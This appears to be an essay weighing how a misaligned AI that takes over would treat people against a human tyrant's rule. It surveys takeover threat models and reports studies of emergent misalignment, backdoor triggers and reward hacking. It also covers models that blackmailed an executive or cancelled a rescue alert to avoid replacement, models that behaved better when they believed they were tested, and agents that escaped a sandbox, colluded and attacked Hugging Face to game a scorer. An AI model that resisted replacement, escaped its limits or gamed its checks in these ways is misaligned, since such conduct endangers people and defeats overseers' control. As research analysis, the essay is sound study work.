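Slight care would protect people if the AI valued their survival more than the billionth or so of its resources needed to ensure it, and if it acted on that value. Greenblatt describes several reasons it might not. An impatient AI could see a month's delay as a serious loss. If AIs were competing for resources, any that slowed down to protect people might fall behind. An AI might also never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens with people and organisations.

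Nate Soares doubts that a misaligned AI would care about people even a little. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that making an AI care that much is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Horses survived the invention of the car, although in much smaller numbers, because some people like them. Soares thinks developers don't know how to make an AI like people that way.

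The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Soares's post. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He argued that with so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on preserving the environment, respecting gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. He could see an argument for a 50% chance that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that made it, but not for 90%.

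In another exchange, Christiano added that humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, so it would be surprising if AIs were reliably a million times less kind. He found one counterargument fairly compelling at first. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and this could remove any kindness that got in the way. However, that would happen only if kindness was a handicap in training, and developers mostly reward AIs for treating people well.

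Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what somebody wants, and few of them would give people a good life. An AI might grant wishes that ruined the people who made them. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up. Soares thought that if humans met a young alien species, they would be tempted to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. Christiano answered that ordinary people who want to help somebody ask first, and try something else if the person hates the idea.

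Soares and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Soares said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He had also conceded in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. He didn't count being replaced by an improved copy as survival. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an AI that cared slightly would care about actual people or a distorted version of them. Christiano's evidence from human behaviour is weaker on that point, because people have looked after wolves' descendants for thousands of years but bred them into dogs.

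An AI that cares about actual people might still do no more for them than keep them alive. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each human it kills, gains 1,000 points from using a star for itself, and gains 10 from letting humans use it. Killing eight billion people would lose this AI as many points as giving up eight million stars, so it would try very hard to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star, because it would get 990 fewer points than if it used the star itself.

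### Trade with a much stronger partner

Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is economists' standard argument that the strong gain by trading with the weak. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania does. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

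The law of comparative advantage compares trading with another country to leaving it alone. It does not rule out that a country could do better still by seizing the other's land. Yudkowsky points out that horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. People's work could likewise stop covering the cost of keeping them alive.

A much weaker trading partner can still be useful. The research group AI Impacts estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for human cleaners in the United States. People can't make this trade because they can't explain it to the ants. An AI and people could at least talk to each other. But a sufficiently advanced AI could design better workers than humans, and Soares expects it to take people apart once it can make a better trading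 partner out of the same atoms.

If an AI kept people alive for their work, they would be safe only until a machine could do that work more cheaply. Their wages would have to cover what they needed to live, and anyone unable to work would depend on workers for support.

### The cost and danger of killing people

An AI that could win a war against humanity might still hesitate if the war would wreck factories it needed or carried a risk of defeat. Greenblatt adds that sparing people could help it keep human allies while still securing power. An AI would have these reasons to spare people only if it were strong enough to take over but too weak to do so safely and with little damage.

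A weak AI also has the most reason to kill. Christiano thinks it might threaten mass death to make governments back down, or might have no way to stop people from opposing it except by killing them. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second to challenge the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent that.

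A very powerful AI would need few of its resources to either kill or guard people. Christiano expects that it could protect itself from humanity with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter observes that even several superintelligent AI guards per person would use little energy compared with what that person's body needs. Fear of human resistance is therefore most likely to cause mass killing around the time of the takeover. Afterwards, that fear would matter much less, and whether people lived would depend on the AI's other reasons for killing or sparing them.

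### Hedging against other powerful agents

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them if it expected to meet someone who does care about them. For example, aliens might offer it something in exchange for living humans, who could then end up in something like a zoo. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a way for humans to make such an offer themselves.

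If humanity succeeds at alignment in some possible worlds and settles much of the universe, its descendants could run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. If a simulated AI takes over but lets people live freely, and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the descendants would reward it with ten real planets. If it harms people or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it would get at most a computer to run on. A misaligned AI in the real world would know that it might be in one of these simulations.

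Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation that would reward it with ten planets for sparing Earth. If it is not in such a simulation, it loses one planet by sparing Earth. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare Earth if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above about 9%. With a reward of *N* planets, the threshold is 1/(*N* + 1), so an offer of 1,000 planets would lower it to about 0.1%.

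Soares has objected to this kind of bargain because the worlds in which humanity succeeds may be extremely rare. If success needed 75 independent events to go humanity's way, each with even odds, it would happen in only about one world in 4 × 10²². The successful worlds would then have too few resources to buy even one star for the others. Matolcsi replies that he thinks success is far more likely than that, and that the AI should also count worlds whose history diverged from this one 200 years ago. Soares also thinks humanity's descendants might prefer to spend their planets on something else. Matolcsi answers that some people, including himself, already intend to honor such a bargain.

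This reason applies only if the AI reasons carefully about simulations, thinks it likely enough that it is in one, and commits itself before it learns more. If so, the terms are quite good. Matolcsi asks the AI to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years and to prevent them from destroying themselves, while it takes the rest of the universe. He would give the AI all ten planets only if it left people alone, fewer if it killed some of them during the takeover, and two if it permanently left even a small population in freedom. An AI satisfied with two planets might therefore keep only a few people. Greenblatt also raises the possibility that another agent would reward an AI for threatening or hurting people, which could be worse for them than death.

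### How many people might die

Greenblatt combines several of these considerations to estimate that, if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive will die on average and the chance of human extinction is around 25%. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's brain against their will so thoroughly that they become a different person, but not if someone willingly becomes software. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

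His estimate has three parts:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | A 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the extinction cases; about 30% die on average |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | An 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | About 25% die on average, on the same condition |

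The first row matters most. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because somebody else would give it something in return. He gives an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough, so people are spared for this reason in 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%, of cases. That leaves a risk of extinction of about 30%, which he lowers to 25% because some AIs might care a lot and others might not want to expand quickly. He expects 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

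These numbers are judgements, since nobody has data on AI takeovers. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and he has changed his estimates. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to something like 20%.

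One reader accepts the structure of Greenblatt's argument but gives no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare people. They think developers who managed to instil real care for humans would probably have prevented the takeover as well. If the chance of a motive is 12% instead of 85%, the AI would have a strong enough motive to spare people in only about 10% of cases, and industrial growth would probably kill nearly everyone in the rest. Another LessWrong writer puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89%, partly because an AI might change its values abruptly as it learned more about the world. Almost everyone estimates that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources, so the range from 50% to 89% comes mostly from disagreement about the AI's motives.

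### Settling instead of fighting

Greenblatt's estimate covers AIs that seize power. He excludes cases in which AIs gain power through deals with people and largely honour those deals. Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to settle with people more often than they fight them. War destroys things that both sides could use, so there is usually a way to divide those things that both prefer to fighting. Barnett says that rational parties go to war mainly because they misjudge each other's strength, cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, or want something they cannot divide. He sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AIs. If transformative AI arrives this century, he thinks there is about a 5% chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction.

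Humans and an AI could reach a settlement that gives people a lot or very little. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 100 units, the winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of *c* units by fighting. If humans would win with probability *w*, they expect 100*w* − *c* from fighting and will accept any share above that (or above zero, if the figure is negative). The AI expects 100(1 − *w*) − *c*, so it will offer humans at most 100*w* + *c*. The last column assumes that they settle midway between these two limits.

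| | Humans' chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Least humans accept | Most the AI offers | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match | 50% | 20 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| AI much stronger | 10% | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| AI certain to win | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI certain to win at almost no cost | 0% | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

If people need 5 units to live as well as they do now, the first two settlements would give them enough. Once the AI is certain to win, even its highest offer would leave them far worse off. They would still accept, because refusing would get them nothing.

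A critic of Barnett makes the same objection, and adds that people need a large share of the resources available at the start. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take roughly 5% of the world's land, and farming now takes about a third of it. Greenblatt's billionth is a share of everything the AI could eventually reach, so it does not contradict these figures. A patient AI with no rivals might consider giving up a third of Earth's land trivial, but an AI racing others to build factories might not.

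### Whether the AI would keep the deal

A settlement also has to hold after the balance of power changes. Humans who got 50 units in an even match would get only 0.5 if the AI reopened the bargain once it was certain to win. If they expected this to happen after one year out of ten, their average share would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 5.5. Fighting at once would give them 30 on average, so they would have a reason to attack early, and the AI could anticipate this and strike first.

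Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people should not make a deal with a weak AI expecting it to keep its word once it is superintelligent. They see no reason why it would develop anything like human honour, and nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking a promise. Even humans have often broken promises to people who became too weak to object, as European colonists did with some Native American treaties. A young AI might mean what it promised and still not feel bound by it later, just as few adults feel bound by a promise they made at age four.

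Yudkowsky and Soares accept that two superintelligences could make binding deals if each could examine how the other reasoned. They proved mathematically that simple programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. Humans cannot read an AI's mind well enough to do this, which puts them in the position of someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, without being able to tell which. At a price of $8,000, the buyer should refuse unless the chance that it works is above 80%, and a salesman who knows the buyer cannot tell has no need to sell good cars.

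Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to make cooperation worthwhile before AIs become that strong. They argue that present law leaves humans and human-level AIs with different goals in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. According to an earlier abstract of the article, a right not to suffer needless harm would do little to change this. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future trade if it attacked.

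How long this would keep the peace depends on how much an AI gains from trading with people. Suppose trade is worth 2 units a year to the AI, and a takeover would give it a one-off gain of 30. If it does not discount the future, it gains more from trade than from a takeover if it expects trade to last more than 15 years. If it learns to do nearly all human work itself and trade is worth only 0.1 units a year, trade would have to last more than 300 years. The rights might prevent a takeover by a moderately capable AI, but on their own they give much less protection against one that could easily overpower humanity.

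One argument for Barnett's side does not depend on human labour. If there were many AIs, each would one day be obsolete and weaker than its successors, so they might all want a rule against robbing the weak, which could protect human property too. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that AIs could just as well divide everything among themselves and leave people out. European empires conquered other peoples even while constantly fighting one another. The argument for a shared rule is stronger if human property rights are already part of the law that the AIs rely on, because removing those rights might make every AI less sure of its own.

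### What the survivors would have

The ways in which people might survive differ a lot on the five measures.

| People survive because | Survival | Suffering | Rights | Influence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cares about them slightly | Likely, for those who outlive the takeover | Possibly low | None if the price of sparing them rises above what the AI will pay | None over the AI | Very unlikely |
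| It cares about a distorted version of them | Doubtful, since it may remake them | Anything from bliss to horror | None | None | Very unlikely |
| Their work is useful | Only while the work pays for their keep | Depends on their wages | None | Some, if they can stop work | Unlikely, and less likely as machines improve |
| It hopes for a reward from another agent | Likely for at least some people | Depends on what the agent pays for | Possibly one, a permanent ban on harming them | None over the AI | Very unlikely |
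| They settled while they could still fight | Likely while the deal holds | Perhaps no more than now | Contract and property rights, if the AI keeps to them | A lot at first | Possible until the AI no longer fears them |

In the slight-care row, people live as a protected remnant. They might have good food, excellent medicine and their own local government, and the AI might never interfere. But they could not stop it from moving them into shelters or using Earth for something else. They would be in the same position as the slaves with a kind master, but without hope of a change in the law.

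Matolcsi's bargain comes closest to giving a remnant of humanity a real right. The AI would change its own code early on to ban harming people, and the ban would remain even after the AI concluded that it was not in a simulation and would get no reward. People would still have no say over what the AI did elsewhere or which of their inventions it prevented.

How a misaligned AI that keeps some humans alive compares with a tyrant depends largely on how many people die first. In the earlier example, comfort without influence was worth 80 and the tyrant's rule had an expected value of 35. If half of all people die, as Greenblatt expects on average, the AI's expected value is 40, slightly higher than the tyrant's. If 89% die, it is about 9.

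## What present AI systems show about how a misaligned AI would treat people

Estimates of how many people a misaligned AI would spare depend mostly on guesses about its motives. No existing AI can overpower humanity, but researchers can train one badly on purpose, question it, and watch what it does when its task conflicts with somebody's interests. The results bear on three hypotheses about a misaligned AI's character:

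- It might be indifferent, so that people matter to it only as tools or obstacles.
- It might be mostly decent but unwilling to give up control. Davidson's claim that AIs are already nicer than people makes this more likely.
- It might be cruel, because it learned from human writing, which contains a lot of cruelty.

Each hypothesis makes different predictions:

| Situation | Indifferent | Mostly decent | Cruel |
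|---|---|---|---|
| People are in its way | Harms them if that is cheapest | Looks for a way round, even at some cost | Harms them, perhaps more than it needs to |
| People are no use to it and no obstacle | Ignores them | Helps them | May harm them anyway |
| Somebody tries to switch it off | Stops them by whatever works | Stops them as gently as it can | Stops them and may take revenge |

An AI that harms people when it gains nothing by it shows evidence of cruelty. Researchers have to look at how an AI treats people who obstruct its goals to tell whether it is decent or merely indifferent.

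### A model trained to write bad code

Researchers found the best-known evidence of something like cruelty in an AI system by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying whether language models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security flaw, and nothing in the text pointed out the flaw.

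As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper that Betley and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. It rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The alignment rating made the team curious, so they asked the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. Then they tried harmless questions. When a user complained about her husband, the model suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. When asked for its wish, it said it wanted to be able to kill humans who were dangerous to it.

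About 20% of the modified GPT-4o's answers to a short list of selected questions were clearly misaligned, as were 5.9% of its answers to a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

The result is hard to dismiss because two control copies of the model showed no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The team trained one copy on the same requests with secure code. They trained the other on the same insecure answers, but with users asking for insecure code for educational purposes. Since the insecure code was the same, the difference must have come from its context. An assistant is doing its job when it writes insecure code for a class, but it betrays a trusting user by slipping the code in. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, concluded that intention matters as well as code.

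The team also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one, which they had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken model but gave more malicious answers to innocent ones. Its training had therefore done something other than weaken its safeguards.

Other groups soon reproduced the effect, which Betley and colleagues had named emergent misalignment. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. This produced broad misalignment in every subject, while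 training on correct answers produced none. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers instead of giving it bad ones to copy. This matters because developers could accidentally reward bad answers that their graders miss. When OpenAI's models learned to cheat on real programming tasks, they showed 0% misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

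Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment.

The effect is therefore real, but the percentages are less reliable. Domingues and colleagues note that the rates depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers, and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, dangerous content and anti-human sentiment, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. Reckless medical advice can count as much as a call to enslave humanity, so a 20% rate does not mean that a model is hostile to people a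 fifth of the time.

### Answers about ruling the world

Betley and colleagues asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world. TechIssuesToday, relaying a report by Ars Technica, quotes an answer in which the model said it would eliminate its opponents and order the "mass slaughter of anyone who doesn't accept me as the one true leader".

An indifferent AI would have no reason to care whether anyone accepted it as the one true leader. Human tyrants want that, and the model presumably learned it from text about them. Futurism reports another answer, in which the model expressed admiration for the AI in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". That AI kills most of humanity and keeps five people alive to torture for eternity.

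Other answers sound more calculating. One gave the model's own safety as a reason to kill dangerous humans, the kind of reason Omohundro expected almost any capable AI to have. Another was that AIs should enslave humans. These answers don't form a plan, since nobody can both enslave people and exterminate them. Evans similarly notes that the models' responses are sometimes nice and sometimes malicious.

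An ordinary model can give a very different answer. A commenter on Davidson's post described asking Claude Sonnet 3.6 whether a more powerful version of itself would serve as a guardian in a world government. Claude answered that it would be extremely hesitant to take direct power, would do so only to prevent a catastrophe, and would work towards handing power back. It also said that power might corrupt its values. This answer doesn't show that Claude is decent, because an AI that had merely learned what people like to hear would also give it.

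The usual tests are also poor at detecting an AI that is decent but won't give up control. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions, about five of which concern power. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. An answer that only expressed a desire for more power did not count. An AI that wanted to run the world for everyone's benefit might therefore get a perfect score.

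### Where the malice comes from

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that people can get a malicious AI without setting out to build one. The argument that AIs lack human motives for cruelty implies the opposite. Betley and colleagues did not intend to make their model malicious, and the training examples contained no violence or opinions about humans. The model didn't need an evolutionary history of cruelty because it had already learned from human text how cruel characters talk.

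Wang and colleagues support this explanation with evidence from inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. Among the 1,000 most promising of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important was active mainly on passages in which morally questionable characters were speaking, so they called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made misaligned models behave better.

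"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns many characters from its first training on text, and that later training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other traits. Some of the models that reasoned in writing before answering mentioned a "bad boy persona" in that reasoning.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this account. It measures how similar each test question is to the fine-tuning examples, based on the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a question was to the examples, the more "evil" the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (At −1, distance would predict the order perfectly.) On the paper's account, the model extends what it learned to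 similar questions, which is fundamentally different from taking on a new persona. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled, because each theory relies on different models and data.

The dispute affects what people should expect from an AI in power. If a small fault in training can strengthen an entire character, an AI that learned to cheat at programming might also treat its subjects as a villain would. If the malice spreads only to questions like those in its training, the AI might write malicious code but treat people in an ordinary way.

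So far, this misalignment has been easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well. They warn that this may not apply to other kinds of misalignment. An AI that had taken over would also be unlikely to let anyone retrain it.

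Even a small chance that a misaligned AI would be cruel can change how it compares with a tyrant. In the earlier example with worse torture, mass torture was worth −300 and the tyrant's rule had an expected value of 15. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 60% chance of being indifferent and killing everyone, worth 0, and a 40% chance of being mostly decent and giving people lives worth 80. Its expected value is 32, about twice the tyrant's. If the chance of indifference is instead 55%, and there is a 5% chance that the AI is cruel and tortures everyone, its expected value drops to 17. If more of the probability shifts from indifference to cruelty, the AI becomes worse than the tyrant once the chance of cruelty passes about 6%. These probabilities are invented, and going from malicious answers to mass torture is a big step, but anyone who prefers the AI because it would never torture people has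 to be fairly sure of that.

### Human lives against the model's goals

The malicious answers came from models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad examples. Other researchers have tested how much ordinary models value people.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They looked for a set of values that would explain the choices, much as an economist infers what shoppers value from what they buy. The larger models made fairly consistent choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that it gave different weights to lives in different countries. Its makers had not intended this. But the test forces a model to choose even when it has almost no preference, and the model gives up nothing by choosing one written description over another.

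Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models from several companies by having each run the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway.

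In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The models could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers, and most did so in at least some runs. Anthropic called this setup extremely contrived and reported no case of such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to endanger people made harmful behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it.

This looks more like indifference than cruelty. The models harmed the executive because he was in the way of something they were trying to do or keep. Their behavior also counts against calling them simply decent, since a decent AI would accept being replaced rather than let a man suffocate. But most of these models are polite and helpful in daily use, so a system may seem decent until somebody threatens its goals. If so, its concern for people is real but small, and would protect them only when it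 had to give up little to do so.

### Obedience to the wrong person

An AI does not have to be hostile to anyone to serve a tyrant. It only has to obey him.

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested obedience to dishonest orders in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. People told either a human or a language model to report die rolls for them, and higher numbers earned more money. Language models were far more likely than humans to obey an order to cheat as much as possible. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it.

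Lying about a die roll is much less serious than firing on a crowd. Developers train models much harder to refuse violence than petty fraud, so a model that will cheat for a few cents may well refuse to help with a coup. Even so, the human subjects, who were strangers on small pay, refused to cheat more often than the models did. This is some evidence against the hope that AI soldiers would hold back as the East German forces did in Leipzig.

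A model's refusals also depend on its training, and further training can remove them. OpenAI trains "helpful-only" versions of some models to answer every request and keeps them for internal use. When Wang and colleagues tested one based on GPT-4o, it scored 7% for misalignment, mostly because of a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. It showed no general hostility to people. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that nothing stops people from undoing much of a model's alignment if they can keep training it after its release.

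A hostile model can therefore be less obedient than a friendly one. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model was hostile but often refused malicious requests, while OpenAI's helpful-only model was mostly friendly and trained to refuse nothing. A ruler would want the more obedient model, and its friendliness would not protect the people living under him if he ordered it to hurt them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

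In July 2026, AI agents harmed outsiders without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced, when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

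OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigate the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately collaborated through an unauthorised channel. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task in the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

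The agents were trying to get a good score. According to early accounts, they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. METR later concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked. On either account, they targeted Hugging Face because it had something they could use, not out of hostility.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, had much the same impression. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do. This matches the indifferent column of the table. Hugging Face's staff and customers were only the owners of a system the agents were trying to get into, and the agents did not damage it for its own sake.

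The agents' behavior varied. At least one worked out that another was probably uploading malicious files, called this malicious and refused to take part, which looks like decency. About 500 others also stayed out of the attack, though they may not all have had moral reasons. The agent that refused did not stop the rest, so the outcome for Hugging Face was the same. If an AI takeover involved many copies with different characters, a decent minority might help people only if it could restrain the others.

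The agents' own records are not entirely reliable evidence of motive. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. CyberScoop reports that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour that led to the incident had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

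### The case for a ruthless superintelligence

Nearly all this evidence comes from language models and agents built on them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks we can learn little from it about superintelligence. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that without new technical ideas, a superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

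Byrnes starts by asking how an AI could found companies or invent new sciences, since choosing actions at random wouldn't work. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does that. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about.

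Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitating humans, and that they aren't ruthless because most humans aren't. But he thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He expects superintelligence to come either from another kind of AI or from language models that somebody has given the full power of consequentialism. In both cases, the system would search for whatever achieves its goals.

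Such a search turns harmless goals into dangerous ones. If an AI is meant to value a person's happiness, the search may arrive at drugging the person by force. If it is meant to think lying is bad, it may instead learn that getting caught is bad. Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became popular know this from experience. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain their ruthlessness, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI something similar.

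The strongest reply comes from a commenter on Byrnes's post, who grants that a superintelligence would have to pursue goals but points out that humans do too, and most aren't ruthless. The commenter argues that if a language model has already picked up something like human social instincts from imitation, developers could build its goal-seeking on top of them. The commenter also notes that developers are using more and more reinforcement learning, so Byrnes's studies of where language models get their abilities may soon be out of date.

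Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and expected to develop new sciences, as humanity did. They would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so Byrnes thinks they would have to keep what works. Over the centuries, this would dilute what they had learned from imitating humans.

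This answer is good for the AIs that eventually emerge, but weaker for the AI that first takes power. That AI might still have most of its human-like concern for people. If Omohundro is right that capable AIs protect their goals, it would try to keep that concern from fading, though it would then have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. The commenter defends the optimists but expects developers to make such systems ruthless by accident unless they know what they're doing or get very lucky.

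The superintelligence Byrnes expects, however, would be indifferent rather than cruel. It would have no toxic persona learned from novels and dictators' speeches, and it would torture people only if doing so served its goals. If language models are decent because they imitate human text, that imitation also gives them cruel characters to play. An AI that stayed close to human text would therefore be more likely to spare people than the one Byrnes expects, but also more likely to want to hurt them. Someone who fears torture far more than death may prefer the indifferent AI.

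### What nobody can test

The models that threatened executives and the agents that broke into Hugging Face all ran on other people's computers, and people could switch them off. They also had little to gain or lose. One of Davidson's readers made the same point about experiments that compare models' generosity with people's. The reader guessed that Claude is more altruistic than the typical Westerner and that other models are about the same or a bit worse, but added that a model in such a game cannot win money and would have nothing to spend it on.

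Models may also behave differently when they think they are in a test. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Recognizing the test may therefore have made the model look better than it would be in real use. A model might also behave worse in a test than in real use, if it treats an obviously contrived story as fiction and plays the villain.

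Some behaviour is too rare for tests to catch. If a model gives no cruel answers in 1,000 independent tries, the true rate of cruel answers could still be as high as about 0.3%. That rate would hardly matter in a chatbot, but an AI that ran the world might make a million decisions a day about individual people, and at 0.3%, 3,000 of them would be cruel.

The hardest problem is that gaining power may change how an AI behaves. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The models became misaligned when the trigger was present but otherwise seemed normal, so someone who didn't know the trigger would not have found the problem by asking ordinary questions. For a misaligned AI, the trigger could be the moment when people can no longer switch it off. Researchers can test a model by pretending to give it that kind of power,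 but a model capable of taking over might recognise the pretence.

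## How a human ruler with secure power would treat people

Nobody has ever had the power that an AI-equipped ruler would have, so his behaviour is as hard to test in advance as a misaligned AI's. But historians know a fair amount about what the worst rulers of the past few thousand years did with less power.

### Three of the worst regimes

The Khmer Rouge, Pol Pot's communist movement, ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. It drove people out of the cities to work the land, abolished private property and treated even spouses and children as belonging to the state. About two million people died of execution, disease, starvation or exhaustion, according to *GIS for empirical research design*, which uses the regime's killing sites as a case study. That was about a quarter of a population of nearly eight million. In *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), the historian Ben Kiernan estimates that 1.67 million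 people died, or 21% of the population. Estimates of the share of deaths that were executions range from about a third to well over half.

Kiernan estimates that 29% of the Khmer Rouge's "new people" died, compared with 16% of the "base people". The new people were mostly townspeople whom the regime had sent to the countryside, and the base people were peasants who had lived under it before its victory. Though favoured, the base people had no more say in anything than the new people did. The regime also killed at least 12,000 people at its main prison, S-21, many of them from its own ranks.

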